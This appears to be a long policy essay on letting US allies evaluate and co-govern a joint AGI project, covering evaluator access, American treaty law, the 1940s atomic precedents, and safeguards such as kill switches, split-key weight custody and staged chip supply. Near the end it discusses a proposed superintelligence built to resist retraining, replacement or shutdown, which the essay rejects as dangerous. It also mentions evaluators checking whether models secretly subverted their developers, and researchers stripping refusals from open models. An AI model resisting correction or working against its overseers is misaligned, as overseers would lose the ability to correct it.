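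Britain's AI Security Institute has already tested secret models. It worked on Fable 5's safeguards before the launch and tested GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's most powerful model, before its public release. There appears to be no public report of a leak from the institute's work. But ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Anthropic left the institute out of testing Mythos 5.1 in September, for the first time, while giving similar American organisations access. Anthropic hadn't explained why. British officials feared a wider turn to protectionism among American companies.

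### Four ways to let allies in

The options below run from least to most exposed.

| Option | What allies could verify | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| Outside evaluators | How a model behaves in tests they choose | Its abilities and ways round its safeguards |
| Embedded evaluators | How the project trains, uses and monitors models, within agreed limits | Training methods and security weaknesses |
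| Cleared staff in sealed compartments | Their own part of the work, in depth | That part of the work |
| Full joint staffing | Almost everything | Almost everything, including the weights |

Outside evaluators would send questions to a model running on the project's own computers. When METR, an American nonprofit, tested GPT-5.6 Sol this way, OpenAI also let it see the model's raw reasoning and use a version called "railfree". But METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve what it published, according to METR (2026). An allied institute on the same terms could tell its own government only what the agreement allowed, so it would need a written right to report privately to ministers. If the tests leaked, the project could repair a safeguard on its own model, but it couldn't do so on stolen weights.

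Outside tests of a finished model also come too late to catch dangers from its earlier internal use, and they can't examine the monitoring around the model, as Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out.

Embedded evaluators would work inside the project. In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to give such evaluators access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had started giving a METR team this access by 15 October, according to its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards a model for success. Six people from Apollo will spend four months studying whether models could secretly work against their developers.

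OpenAI has kept considerable control. It can withhold information from Apollo for security or intellectual property reasons and will choose which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, but Apollo can report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the pilot but argues that it gives less access than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

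Allied negotiators should study those terms, because Washington would probably offer something similar or worse. They should ask for the right to choose whom their evaluators interview and for protection for the people interviewed. OpenAI dismissed three employees in October over their handling of sensitive information. According to *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), a CNBC report reprinted by Formosa Deportiva, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes.

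Evaluators also need time. Three researchers investigating the Hugging Face attack had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below that of human researchers. Two allied officials on a week's visit would do no better. Agreeing in advance on a few claims for them to check would help, as Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes. One of the claims in its OpenAI pilot is that models haven't tried to subvert the company during internal use. An ally could ask to check the same claim in the AGI project and to see the records behind it.

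Neither the four organisations nor METR at Anthropic works for an allied government, but some have roots in allied countries. Apollo began in London, as did Faculty, the Accenture business leading a separate evaluation at Anthropic. The companies evidently don't see a foreign connection as disqualifying. Allies could seek a place for their own institutes alongside these evaluators, or a right to read the unredacted reports.

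Cleared foreign staff in sealed compartments would do some of the project's work as well as check it. Dutch engineers might improve its chip supply and Japanese engineers might test its models on robots, without either group seeing the weights. This work would help the project, but the Netherlands and Japan would learn little from it about whether the main model was safe. An ally that cares about oversight should prefer a place on the team that reads the monitoring records, even if its scientists would find other jobs more interesting.

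The project could also slow theft by limiting how much data leaves the site each day. At 10 gigabytes a day, smuggling a one-terabyte model out over the network would take 100 days, and somebody might notice. The project would also need to search staff at the door, because someone could still carry out a drive. Neither measure would stop people from remembering how the training worked.

Full joint staffing would follow the Los Alamos model. Allied engineers would hear colleagues' worries at lunch, which is often how people find out that something is wrong, and the project could hire the best people from nine countries. This arrangement would also create the greatest security exposure, although the number of people who can reach the weights matters more than where they come from. As an invented example that leaves out hacking, suppose each American with access has a 1 in 10,000 chance of stealing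 the weights in a given year, and each allied staff member has three times that chance.

| Who can reach the weights | Chance of a theft in a year |
|---|---|
| 1,000 Americans | 9.5% |
| 1,000 Americans and 100 allied staff | 12.2% |
| 100 Americans | 1.0% |
| 90 Americans and 10 allied staff | 1.2% |

Adding 100 allied staff with full access would noticeably raise the risk. But a project that limited access to 100 people, ten of them allied, would be about eight times safer than an all-American project that gave access to 1,000. American officials who object to the ten on security grounds should therefore first justify giving access to 1,000 Americans.

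The project could sensibly start with outside testing by allied institutes, plus a few allied evaluators who work inside the project but can't copy the weights. Full joint staffing could wait until the project's security had improved. The US and its allies should vet allied staff together, since Fuchs got in because the Americans relied on Britain's word. The agreement should also give each allied post a standing export licence. Washington could suspend the licence at once if it had evidence against the person holding the post, but otherwise only with, say, 30 days' notice and written reasons. Without such a licence, another order like June's would lock the evaluators out, possibly when their governments most needed the information.

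## What American law allows

A president could sign an agreement giving allied evaluators their licences, and the next president could cancel it on his first day. The legal form of an American promise largely determines how long it lasts and whether an American court would enforce it.

### Four kinds of promise

In international law, a treaty is any binding agreement between states. American lawyers usually use the word only for agreements that two-thirds of the Senate has approved, according to *International Law and Agreements*, a Congressional Research Service guide (Mulligan 2023). Mulligan cites an estimate that more than 90% of American international agreements are made without that vote. The Space Station and ITER agreements were both made without it, as "executive agreements".

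| Form | Who must approve it | Force in American courts | How a later president could leave | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two-thirds of the Senate | Equal to a statute, if courts can apply it without a further law | Probably alone, unless the Senate or Congress has set limits | NATO, 1949 |
| Agreement approved by both houses | President and a majority in each house | Equal to a statute, on the same condition | Alone, in the government's view, unless the statute says otherwise | ITER, 2006 |
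| Sole executive agreement | President | Usually weaker than a statute | Alone | Quebec Agreement, 1943 |
| Non-binding declaration | Whoever signs it | None | Alone | Pax Silica, 2025 |

A treaty is the hardest option to get. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have 56 of the 100 seats in the next Senate. Even if all of them supported a treaty, it would still need 11 Republicans. The Senate can also attach conditions, which the president must accept before ratifying. Senators who opposed giving allies a vote could insist that allied votes be advisory, and the allies would then have to accept the weaker deal or reject it.

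Leaving a treaty is easier. According to Just Security, the mainstream view is that a president may withdraw if international law permits it and neither the Senate nor Congress has set limits. The Supreme Court declined to settle the matter in Goldwater v. Carter (1979), after President Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan. In January 2026 the Trump administration withdrew from more than 60 agreements and organisations, including the Senate-approved UN climate treaty, according to Lawfare's *Can a President Unilaterally Withdraw—and Rejoin—the UN Climate Treaty?* (2026).

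In 2023 Congress forbade the president to leave NATO without the Senate's consent or an act of Congress. This appears to be the first law of its kind, according to Sokol (2026). *Separation of Powers and NATO Withdrawal* finds no court ruling that would clearly decide a case about it. The Justice Department would probably fight the law. Lawfare reports that the department's lawyers have argued that even the waiting period Congress required before the United States could leave the Open Skies Treaty interfered with the president's exclusive powers.

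An agreement approved by both houses needs only a majority in each, although most Senate bills need 60 votes to end debate. That would mean finding four Republicans instead of the 11 needed for a treaty. According to *International Agreements and U.S. Law*, published by the American Society of International Law, the prevailing view is that such an agreement can do anything a treaty can. Some scholars disagree. John Yoo argues that military alliances and arms control require a treaty. An agreement letting allies veto an American military model would look a lot like arms control. When opponents of the NAFTA trade agreement argued that it should have been a treaty, an appeals court said this was a political question that judges shouldn't answer.

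The Justice Department reasoned in 2018 that a president could withdraw from NAFTA without Congress because he may leave such agreements unless the approving statute restricts him. A statute approving an AGI agreement should therefore expressly restrict withdrawal. *Congressional and Executive Authority Over Foreign Trade Agreements* (Zirpoli, 2025) describes the continuing legal debate over whether a president needs Congress's approval to leave a trade agreement. But even a president who could leave the agreement couldn't repeal the statute, so any allied rights that Congress had written into American law without tying them to the agreement would remain until Congress removed them.

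If a president secretly gives an ally a veto, Congress may unknowingly pass a law that harms the ally. Roosevelt didn't tell Congress that the Quebec Agreement gave Britain a right to withhold consent to the use of the bomb. Leading senators were furious when they learned of it in 1947, and Britain gave up the right in January 1948. Senator Brien McMahon, whose 1946 law had cut off atomic cooperation, reportedly told Churchill years later that he would have written the law differently had he known about the agreement.

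Non-binding declarations are quick and can carry political weight. Congress has required reports on executive agreements since the 1970s because presidents were using them to bypass the Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *International Agreements and Non-binding Instruments* (2026). Since 2023 the requirement has also covered important non-binding instruments. But Mulligan notes that those resting on the authority of the Pentagon or the intelligence agencies are exempt, so Congress might never hear of an understanding about AGI between two defence ministries.

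The State Department's criteria for choosing the form of an international agreement include whether it creates risks for the whole nation and whether it needs new legislation. An agreement on an AGI project would probably do both, which favors a treaty or a vote in both houses. A 1961 law supports the same conclusion, since it generally bars the government from obliging the United States to limit its armaments in a "militarily significant manner" without a treaty or an act of Congress.

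### The company that represented the United States

The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 avoided some of these problems by putting a company between foreign governments and the American state. Officials had argued for months about who should own the satellites. According to Forethought, the Pentagon wanted private ownership because it thought legislation would take too long, the State Department wanted public ownership so that it could negotiate with other governments, and the Justice Department worried about a monopoly. The compromise was COMSAT, a company in which telephone companies bought half the shares and the public bought the rest. Each group had six directors, and the president appointed three more.

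The Act declared that COMSAT was not a government agency, but required it to notify the State Department of its business negotiations with foreign bodies. In 1964, governments signed one agreement, and COMSAT and the foreign telecommunications bodies signed another that covered money and operations. When European votes blocked a contract, they stopped a company from spending the partners' money, rather than an American official from using a power that Congress had given him, so there was much less basis for a constitutional objection.

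Congress could create a similar company to hold the American shares and cast the American votes in an AGI project. The government should appoint only a minority of its directors. In Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation (1995), the Supreme Court treated the passenger railway Amtrak as part of the government for the purpose of individual rights, although its statute said otherwise. The Court reasoned that Congress had created Amtrak for public purposes and that the government had permanent authority to appoint most of its board. An AGI company treated the same way might face the same constitutional objections as a federal department.

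### Constitutional limits

If the Senate approved Forethought's treaty and the project's board voted to bar an American company from releasing a model, the vote alone probably wouldn't be enforceable in an American court. In NRDC v. EPA (2006), an environmental group argued that American regulators had allowed more of the pesticide methyl bromide than the parties to the Montreal Protocol had agreed to at a later meeting. A federal appeals court refused to treat the later decision as law, saying that doing so would raise serious doubt about whether Congress could delegate lawmaking to an international body in this way.

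Curtis Bradley, a law professor, similarly argued in 2003 that courts should presume an international body's decisions have no direct effect in domestic law. Edward Swaine argued in 2004 that the constitutional objections to such bodies are weaker than they look, partly because giving them some authority disperses power, as American federalism does. An ally should draft with Bradley's view in mind, since the court leaned that way. The safest course is a statute directing a named American official to carry out the board's decisions. Lawyers could still disagree about whether Congress may require that official to obey every decision or must leave the official some discretion.

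The Appointments Clause is a separate obstacle to giving allies a binding vote on American licences. The Supreme Court held in Buckley v. Valeo (1976) that anyone who exercises significant authority under federal law must be appointed as the clause prescribes, usually by the president with the Senate's consent. An allied minister with such a vote would not meet this requirement.

Trade law has a useful precedent. Under agreements with Canada and later Mexico, panels that include foreign members have reviewed American duties on unfairly cheap imports, and American agencies have had to act on their rulings. Opponents called this unconstitutional, but courts dismissed their cases on other grounds. Congress also provided that if a court struck down the panels' binding force, the president could accept their decisions himself. An AGI statute could copy that clause. Allies could also nominate candidates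 for the kind of expert board that Hastings-Woodhouse proposes, with the president appointing from their list. The members would be American officials, although the president might be able to dismiss them.

An allied veto over military use would face the strongest objection, because the president commands the armed forces. American troops have served under foreign commanders, and the Justice Department argued in 1996 that Congress couldn't forbid a president to place them under UN control. But in those cases the president chose the arrangement and could end it. A president would have a good argument against a veto he couldn't override. Supporters of the veto could reply that Congress decides which weapons the armed forces buy. A law forbidding the Pentagon to buy models that hadn't passed an allied review would therefore be easier to defend than a law letting allies stop an operation.

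An ally also can't rely on a ruling from an international court. Medellín v. Texas (2008) concerned José Medellín, one of 51 Mexicans whose convictions the International Court of Justice had told the United States to review because the authorities hadn't informed them of their right to contact their consulate. The Supreme Court accepted that the ruling bound the United States under international law, but held that American courts didn't have to apply it unless Congress passed a law requiring them to. It also held that President Bush, who had ordered state courts to comply, couldn't do so on his own. Texas executed Medellín that August. Similarly, an ally could win a ruling against the release of a model, and the release could still go ahead.

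Finally, no treaty can spend American money by itself, as an appeals court said in Edwards v. Carter (1978), a case about the Panama Canal. Congress normally votes money a year at a time, so it could withhold the project's funding without breaking American law, as it did for a while with ITER. Congress can vote some money in advance, as it does for veterans' health care, but a later Congress can take back whatever the project hasn't spent.

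### Secrets, weapons and foreign owners

Rules set by the president govern most sharing of classified information with other governments. Officials must generally find that the recipient will protect the information about as well as the United States would, and that the United States gains at least as much as it gives away. A president could therefore start or stop briefing an allied planning group without Congress.

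If the US government classed a model as a weapon, the Arms Export Control Act would apply. Allied governments would need American approval to receive the technical details and to pass them to anyone else. According to Forethought, Intelsat had trouble getting information about military satellites for this reason. In 2024 the State Department exempted much defence trade with Britain and Australia from licensing, and Canada already had an exemption. The other five allies on Forethought's list of founders would mostly need licences.

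A company can also lose secret work because of foreign influence. A contractor with access to classified information must show that foreigners can't use ownership, control or influence to reach its secrets or disrupt the work. A foreigner can have such influence through a contract, without owning any shares or ever using the power, so an allied veto might count. Restrictions on foreign influence can allow a company to keep doing secret work. The American arm of Britain's BAE Systems, for example, does so under an agreement that limits what its parent can see and decide. Under a stricter arrangement, Americans with clearances cast most of the foreign owner's votes. If officials applied that arrangement to an allied veto, Americans would decide whether to use the veto.

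The Atomic Energy Act is a more promising template, because Congress wrote the conditions for sharing into it. A country that wants American reactors or nuclear fuel must first promise, among other things, not to pass the material on without American consent. The president negotiates an "agreement for cooperation" and sends it to Congress. It can take effect after about 90 days of congressional session unless both houses pass a resolution against it. The president can veto that resolution, so opponents would usually need two-thirds of each house. Separate provisions for military work let the United States resume cooperation with Britain on nuclear weapons in 1958.

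A law for AGI modeled on the one for nuclear agreements could list the conditions for admitting an ally, such as joint vetting of staff, protection for model weights and a ban on passing them on. Any president could then admit allies that met the conditions, without the 67 Senate votes needed for a treaty. But nuclear agreements mostly control what the partner does with American technology, so Congress would have to write the allies' rights over the United States from scratch, and opponents would concentrate on that part.

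### What Congress did about model weights in 2026

As of the start of December 2026, Congress appears to have passed no law on exporting model weights. The June directive to Anthropic relied on older export law. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that Trump has taken control of model releases without explicit authority from Congress. The government's lawyers would presumably answer that the export statutes are broad enough. A court ruling against the government would free allied users from bans like the one in June, but it would also weaken any licence a president had promised an ally under the same powers.

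The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act, the closest thing to a bill on weights, targets foreign adversaries who extract the technical features of closed American models. The text on the US Congress record lists weights among those features. A House committee approved an amended version on 22 April, a week after its introduction, according to Congress Docket's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026). The Senate's BLADE Act would publish a list of foreign entities that copy American models by "distillation" (training a new model on the answers of an existing one) and direct the government to impose export controls and sanctions on them, according to Nextgov's *Tech Bills of the Week* (2026). Lau and colleagues report that lawmakers were circulating language from it for the annual defence bill in November.

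Neither bill appears to set rules for sharing weights with an ally. The AI OVERWATCH Act, which a House committee approved by 42 votes to 2 in January, would let Congress block sales of advanced chips to adversaries, much as it can block arms sales, according to Lawfare. The act doesn't cover models, but a similar system for weights would give members of Congress who oppose an ally a chance to block each transfer.

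Other bills would create a power that allies could try to influence. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend the development or use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), a survey by the law firm Crowell & Moring. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators also want the government to have a blocking power. Allies could ask for an amendment that let them petition the Secretary and required a written answer within, say, ten days. Because an American official would still make the decision, this would avoid most of the constitutional objections, but allies would have no veto.

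### Redrafting an allied veto

Suppose an American company owns a frontier model, and the United States and eight allies want releases to require the consent of five of those allies. A first draft might put all the terms in an agreement between the governments. The table shows where opponents would probably challenge it.

| First draft | Likely objection | Redraft |
|---|---|---|
| No company may deploy a covered model unless five allied governments consent | Foreign officials would exercise federal power | The company puts the restriction in its own charter |
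| American courts shall enforce the allies' decisions | Courts may refuse unless Congress passes a law | The company accepts private arbitration |
| The rule covers the armed forces | The president's command, and the 1961 law on armaments | Congress separately limits what the Pentagon buys |
| Allies shall receive all test results | Secrecy rules and export licences | The company shares what its licences allow, and allies may refuse consent if they see too little |
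| The United States shall pay the company $10 billion a year | Only Congress can spend the money | Allies pay their own contributions directly, in yearly instalments |

In the redraft, the company would issue one special share to a trust. Each ally would appoint a trustee, and five of the eight trustees would have to agree to a release. The charter might say:

> The company will not deploy a covered model, or release its weights, without the written consent of the holder of the special share. The holder must reply within 21 days, and silence counts as consent. The share carries no dividends and no power to choose directors, order a release or see classified information. If a lawful order compels the company to deploy a model, the company may obey but must tell the holder within 24 hours.

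The United States has used a similar device itself. When Japan's Nippon Steel bought U.S. Steel in 2025, the American government received a "golden share" that let the president block certain decisions, such as moving the headquarters.

OpenAI and Anthropic are Delaware companies, and Delaware lets a charter give a class of shares special voting rights. An ordinary contract would be riskier. In 2024 a Delaware judge struck down much of an agreement that required a company's board to get its founder's approval for major decisions. The state changed its law within months to permit such contracts, but many corporate lawyers opposed the change. The charter should also require the trust's consent to amend the clause granting the voting rights or to move the model to another company.

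Arbitration avoids much of the problem in Medellín. Under a 1958 convention, American courts enforce private arbitration agreements and awards involving foreign parties, and Mulligan cites a 2021 ruling that part of the convention applies without further legislation. If the company broke its promise, arbitrators could order it to withdraw the model or pay an agreed sum. The sum should be a fair estimate of the allies' loss, such as the return of their contributions, because a court could refuse to enforce a penalty.

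The redraft would still need action by the US government. The committee that reviews foreign investment can treat a special share as control, and the Pentagon could treat it as foreign influence and withdraw the company's clearance. Congress could pass a short act stating that this share, with these limits, is neither control nor foreign influence. The act would need only a simple majority in each chamber and 60 votes to end debate in the Senate. Without it, the allies could ask the committee and the Pentagon for written approval, though a later administration might reopen the question.

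The special share would bind the company but not the United States. The government could try to force a release under the Defense Production Act, which lets it direct companies for national defence, or it could take the model and pay for it. Lawyers would disagree about how far the Act reaches, because Congress wrote it in 1950 with factories in mind. The allies could ask the government to promise by contract to do neither. Such a contract wouldn't stop Congress from changing the law, but it might make the change expensive. In United States v. Winstar (1996), the Supreme Court held the government liable for breaking its promises to savings banks after Congress tightened the rules. Allies with an equally clear promise could claim compensation, but they probably couldn't force the model's withdrawal.

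## Keeping the United States to the agreement

Compensation for a breach would be a poor substitute for AGI, so allies will want an agreement that is difficult as well as illegal to break. Britain once had an American promise about the atomic bomb that was backed only by goodwill.

### The promise of 1943

In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), Roosevelt and Churchill promised a "full and effective" exchange of scientific information and gave the US and UK each a veto over the other's use of the bomb against third parties. A committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would interpret the agreement. The promise was weakest on the design and running of the large plants, most of which the Americans were building. Information about these would be shared through ad hoc arrangements, and only where sharing it would help finish the bomb sooner.

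In September 1944 Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that full collaboration should continue after Japan's defeat unless both countries agreed to end it, according to Arneson's *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*, an internal State Department history. But when the war ended, the Americans told the British that they would stop sharing information until there were new arrangements. In November 1945 President Truman and the British and Canadian prime ministers, Clement Attlee and Mackenzie King, signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation".

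Attlee and Truman disagreed within months about what those words meant. Attlee thought they entitled Britain to the designs it needed for its own plutonium reactors. Truman replied in April 1946 that the phrase was "very general" and that he wouldn't have signed if anyone had told him it covered such help, according to *Control of Atomic Weapons*, an extract from his memoirs. American officials also worried about putting reactors in a country so exposed to attack. Attlee asked King to support his interpretation, but King declined, according to the *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* (1946).

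Truman signed the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, known as the McMahon Act, on 1 August. It banned exchanging information with other countries about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. An American who passed on secret weapons data to help a foreign country could go to prison for 20 years. A treaty or agreement could override the Act only if it was made after the Act became law and the Senate or Congress approved it, and the Quebec Agreement met neither condition.

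British politicians later argued about whose fault this was. Churchill showed Senator McMahon the agreement in January 1952. According to Churchill's account to the House of Commons in 1954, McMahon replied that there would have been no Act if senators had seen the agreement (Hansard (1954)). Attlee said that the American government had been ready to cooperate until the Senate stopped it. Both men were defending their own records, and the dates fit neither account well. The American members of the joint committee had refused the British request in April 1946, more than three months before the Act. If senators had known about the agreement, they might have written a milder law, but Britain probably still wouldn't have got its reactor designs.

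The secrecy also weakened the agreement in London. Churchill's War Cabinet knew that some agreement existed but not what was in it, as Attlee recalled and Churchill more or less accepted (Hansard).

An AGI agreement should avoid vague phrases like "full and effective". It could entitle allies to specific things by a deadline, such as the test results for each new model within ten days. It should also cover whatever replaces today's systems. Churchill thought the 1943 veto would have extended to the hydrogen bomb if it had still been in force (Hansard), but the text referred only to "Tube Alloys", a wartime code name, and an American president could have read it differently.

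### Uranium, and the return of cooperation in 1958

Britain still had uranium ore that the Americans wanted. From July 1946 the two countries split new ore equally, and Britain built up far more than it needed while the American programme ran short. The United States reopened talks in November 1947 largely to get this ore. In the January 1948 deal, Britain gave up its stockpile and its veto, and in return the Americans agreed to exchange information in certain areas, as far as each country's laws allowed. The relevant law was the McMahon Act. Arneson admits that the United States then shared less than Britain wanted, while consistently getting most of the ore.

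Congress loosened the Act a little in 1951, allowing some secret data to go to other nations if the president made the necessary findings (US Congress' *Public Law 235* (1951)). Britain tested an atomic bomb in 1952 and a hydrogen bomb in 1957. In July 1958 Congress amended the law again, and the two governments signed a new agreement the next day. Its preamble refers to both countries' "substantial progress" in atomic weapons, and Eisenhower's *Memorandum Concerning Proposed Agreement With the United Kingdom* (1958), which approved the agreement, notes Britain's. Congress had made such progress a condition for sharing the most sensitive design information, so Britain qualified for this help only after developing weapons without it. The Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 also contributed to the change by making Washington keener to pool science with its allies. But NATO allies with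 no bomb of their own got narrower agreements over the following year.

The US and UK governments' *Co-operation on the Uses of Atomic Energy for Mutual Defence Purposes* (1958) is a weaker commitment on paper than the Quebec Agreement. Each government judges for itself whether sharing something poses an unreasonable risk, and cooperation is subject to each country's laws. Either could end the exchange of information after ten years, with a year's notice. Yet the agreement is still in force after 68 years, because Congress had approved it and each side had something the other wanted. In 2024 the two governments removed the end date on transfers of nuclear materials, according to IPFM's *The United States and the United Kingdom amend the Mutual Defense Agreement* (2024).

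Most allies have no AI equivalent of Britain's nuclear weapons. Forethought's newsletter post on middle powers doesn't advise them to build frontier models, because catching up with the United States looks very hard. The measures below are meant to give allies something else that Washington can't simply take back.

### Half the computers on allied soil

Forethought's Intelsat for AGI would put half of the project's computing power outside the United States. If Washington took over the American sites, the allies could shut down or reuse the others. The United States would immediately lose half of its capacity to run the model, and so about half of the AI workers it could have had.

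The draft treaty puts the second half on the territory of "a Founding Member country or countries". Read literally, this wording would let one country host all of it, and that country could be the United States, which is also a founder. A better clause would name at least four allied hosts and cap each one's share.

Washington could defeat this arrangement without sending anyone abroad, by keeping the newest model off the allied sites, stopping software updates and spare parts, or ordering an American operator to switch the machines off. When the Commerce Department sent its order to Anthropic in June 2026, the company withdrew the two models worldwide, so a server in Frankfurt would not have helped. An allied host therefore needs local staff who can run the site, a stock of parts and an up-to-date copy of the model. Washington would presumably allow that copy only if it was encrypted.

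### A switch in every capital

Forethought also proposes giving the leaders of all nine founding countries access to kill switches on the project's data centres, to stop the United States from seizing full control once it has AGI. The simplest switch is a command sent over a network, which the United States could defeat by unplugging a cable. An allied officer could instead operate a physical switch on site, but guards could remove him.

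An expiring licence would be harder to evade. To keep working, the chips would need a new digital code signed by the founders, say every two weeks, so cutting the cable would shut the data centre down. But chips run software signed by their maker, and Nvidia, which designs most AI chips, is an American company. Washington could order it to sign a version without the check. To prevent that, manufacturers would have to build the founders' signatures into the chips, and allied inspectors would have to examine the chips before installation.

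The newsletter post suggests a blunter measure, in which allies could destroy American data centres if the United States withdrew access to its AI. It credits the idea to the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and mentions a related idea of putting the data centres somewhere easy to attack, such as space. It is hard to imagine an ally such as the Netherlands bombing the United States over lost access to AI, and an American president would probably assume that it wouldn't.

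Rivals could target even a peaceful switch. A Chinese or Russian hacker would need to break into only the least careful of nine governments. Suppose each founder has a 2% chance per year of wrongly triggering its switch through a hack, a mistake or a political quarrel.

| Founders needed to shut down the project | Chance of a wrongful shutdown in a year |
|---|---|
| Any one | 17% |
| Any two | 1.3% |

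Requiring two founders is clearly better, although a single phishing campaign could catch several governments at once.

Switches could also make a crisis worse. An American government planning to break the agreement would disable them first, and allies who suspected this would be tempted to use them while they still worked, perhaps because of a misunderstanding. Washington might reasonably refuse to run its defences on a system that foreign leaders could turn off. Exempting military data centres would meet that objection, but a president trying to seize control would want those data centres most. A switch that took three days to shut the system down would leave time to negotiate, but the weights could also be copied in that time.

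### Six keys out of nine

Split-key custody would protect the model itself. The project would encrypt the weights and divide the key among the founders, and two-thirds of them would have to agree to unlock the weights. Forethought qualifies the proposal with "if technically feasible".

The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the usual method for splitting a key in 1979. Two points fix a straight line, and six points fix a curve described by a polynomial of degree five. The project would choose a random curve of this kind whose height at zero is the key, and give each founder a different point on it. Any six founders could reconstruct the curve and read off the key. Five would learn nothing about the key, because every possible key fits a curve through their five points.

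If nine founders each held a piece of the key and any six pieces could unlock the weights, the United States would need five allies to unlock them. Any four founders could block access by refusing, and up to three could lose their pieces without locking everyone out. But 28 of the 84 possible groups of six don't include the United States, so the allies could unlock the weights without it if they had the encrypted file.

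| Rule | Can the US unlock alone? | Can allies unlock without the US? | Who can refuse? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any six of nine founders | No | Yes, any six | Any four founders |
| The US and any five allies | No | No | The US, or any four allies |
| All nine founders | No | No | Any one founder |

The choice between the top two rows may matter more to allies than any other detail of the device. If any six founders can unlock the weights, allies with their own data centres could keep running the model after the United States withdrew. This is the closest equivalent here to Britain having its own nuclear weapons. Washington would probably insist that the weights never be unlocked without its piece. Allies could then stop the United States from using the model but couldn't use it without American consent, so a dispute would leave everyone without it.

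Split keys protect the weights only while they are encrypted. Encryption has to be in place before training begins, or the company could keep an earlier copy of the weights. The weights must also be decrypted whenever the model runs. If the key went to an ordinary server, its operator could copy the whole model in an afternoon, so the founders would have to send their pieces of the key directly to sealed chips that erase it after, say, a week. The United States could also record the model's answers and use them to train another model.

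Washington could also train the model again if it kept the engineers, the data and the training methods. If a training run takes four months on all of the project's chips, and the time depends only on the number of chips, it would take eight months on half of them.

| What the United States can use | Time to retrain |
|---|---|
| Its half of the project's chips | 8 months |
| Its half, plus half as many again from commercial data centres | 5.3 months |
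| Its half, with new methods that need half the computing | 4 months |
| Its half, after allied switches disable half of those chips | 16 months |

A delay of a few months could be decisive if AI were improving very quickly, but otherwise it could be a nuisance. The keys may give allies little more than that delay, so allies should decide in advance how to use it. They could withhold chips, offer a settlement, or retrain the model themselves if enough of the project's engineers joined them.

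### Chips by instalment

Allies could also supply chips and chipmaking equipment in stages and stop if Washington broke the agreement. Suppose the project needs eight million chips over four years, delivered at 500,000 a quarter and divided equally between American and allied sites. If the United States withdrew after a year, it would have one million chips on its own soil instead of the four million it had expected.

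The threat to stop chip deliveries works only while the remaining chips are worth more to the United States than breaking the agreement. It therefore weakens with every delivery, and fails if AGI arrives before deliveries finish and helps the United States design and make its own chips. Washington could also prepare for a cutoff by ordering more chips than it needs, stockpiling spares or expanding domestic factories, such as TSMC's in Arizona. Taiwan isn't a founder in Forethought's plan, so the allied founders would have to withhold what chip factories need, such as Dutch machines and Japanese materials. Stopping these deliveries would cost their companies sales, and each government would be under pressure to leave it to the others. Supply contracts could reduce that problem by requiring deliveries to stop automatically once an independent panel finds a breach.

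In the uranium talks, Britain handed over its stockpile in one settlement, and had much less to bargain with when the information it got from the United States fell short. This suggests that an ally would do better to tie each shipment to something it had already received.

### A model that refuses to serve one country

The last safeguard is how the model is trained. The draft treaty bans making the model loyal to one country or person. The newsletter post goes further and proposes that middle powers demand a superintelligence that refuses to help the United States or China crush them. The United States would still grow rich and could defend itself. It would give up only the option of taking over other countries, which the author thinks is not an important American goal. In return, those countries would cooperate with it and wouldn't attack its data centres.

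The author also explains why this may be unworkable. To bind the United States, the rule would have to survive attempts to retrain the model, turn it off, replace it, pass new laws or bomb its data centres. That means permanently handing military and political power to an AI, which Americans might well consider insane. Checking the training run wouldn't be enough, because allies would have to be sure that no combination of people and other AI systems could ever overpower this one, which the author compares to predicting who would win a civil war. The handover would probably be gradual, with no clear moment when the promise became irreversible.

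These objections seem decisive against the strong version. If the training went slightly wrong, nobody could correct it, so the allies would have swapped the risk of American domination for a worse one.

A weaker rule, which the model's owners could remove, would have some value. Researchers have repeatedly removed the refusals from openly available models with a small amount of extra training, so the rule wouldn't stop a determined government that had the weights. But someone would have to do the retraining and keep quiet about it, and allied evaluators could notice the change if they were still allowed in. A vague ban on harming allies might lead a model to refuse to draft an ordinary tariff. A short list would be clearer, such as no help with planning an attack on a founder, disabling its power grid or seizing its data centres. The author suggests that middle powers should already be asking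 to see the rules for AI systems the American government uses, and arguing that military AI should obey international law.

### How much of this exists

The technology for splitting a cryptographic key is mature, but the rest of the system is less ready. ICANN, which coordinates the internet's address system, has divided a backup key among seven people, any five of whom can restore it.

Nvidia's data-centre chips since the H100, launched in 2022, have an encrypted mode that lets a customer run models on a cloud company's machines without the company reading the data. The mode wasn't designed to resist an owner who takes the machines apart. In October 2025, researchers including teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue University showed that a device costing less than $1,000, attached to a server's memory, could extract the secret keys that prove a machine is secure. They said this also undermined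 Nvidia's protection. American intelligence agencies would have far more money than the researchers, and unlimited access to any machine on American soil.

Expiring licences for chips exist mainly as research proposals. Nvidia argued publicly in August 2025 that building kill switches into chips would be a gift to hackers. The company has a commercial interest in opposing them, but its point is fair. No government or company appears to have announced a frontier data centre that several states could shut down.

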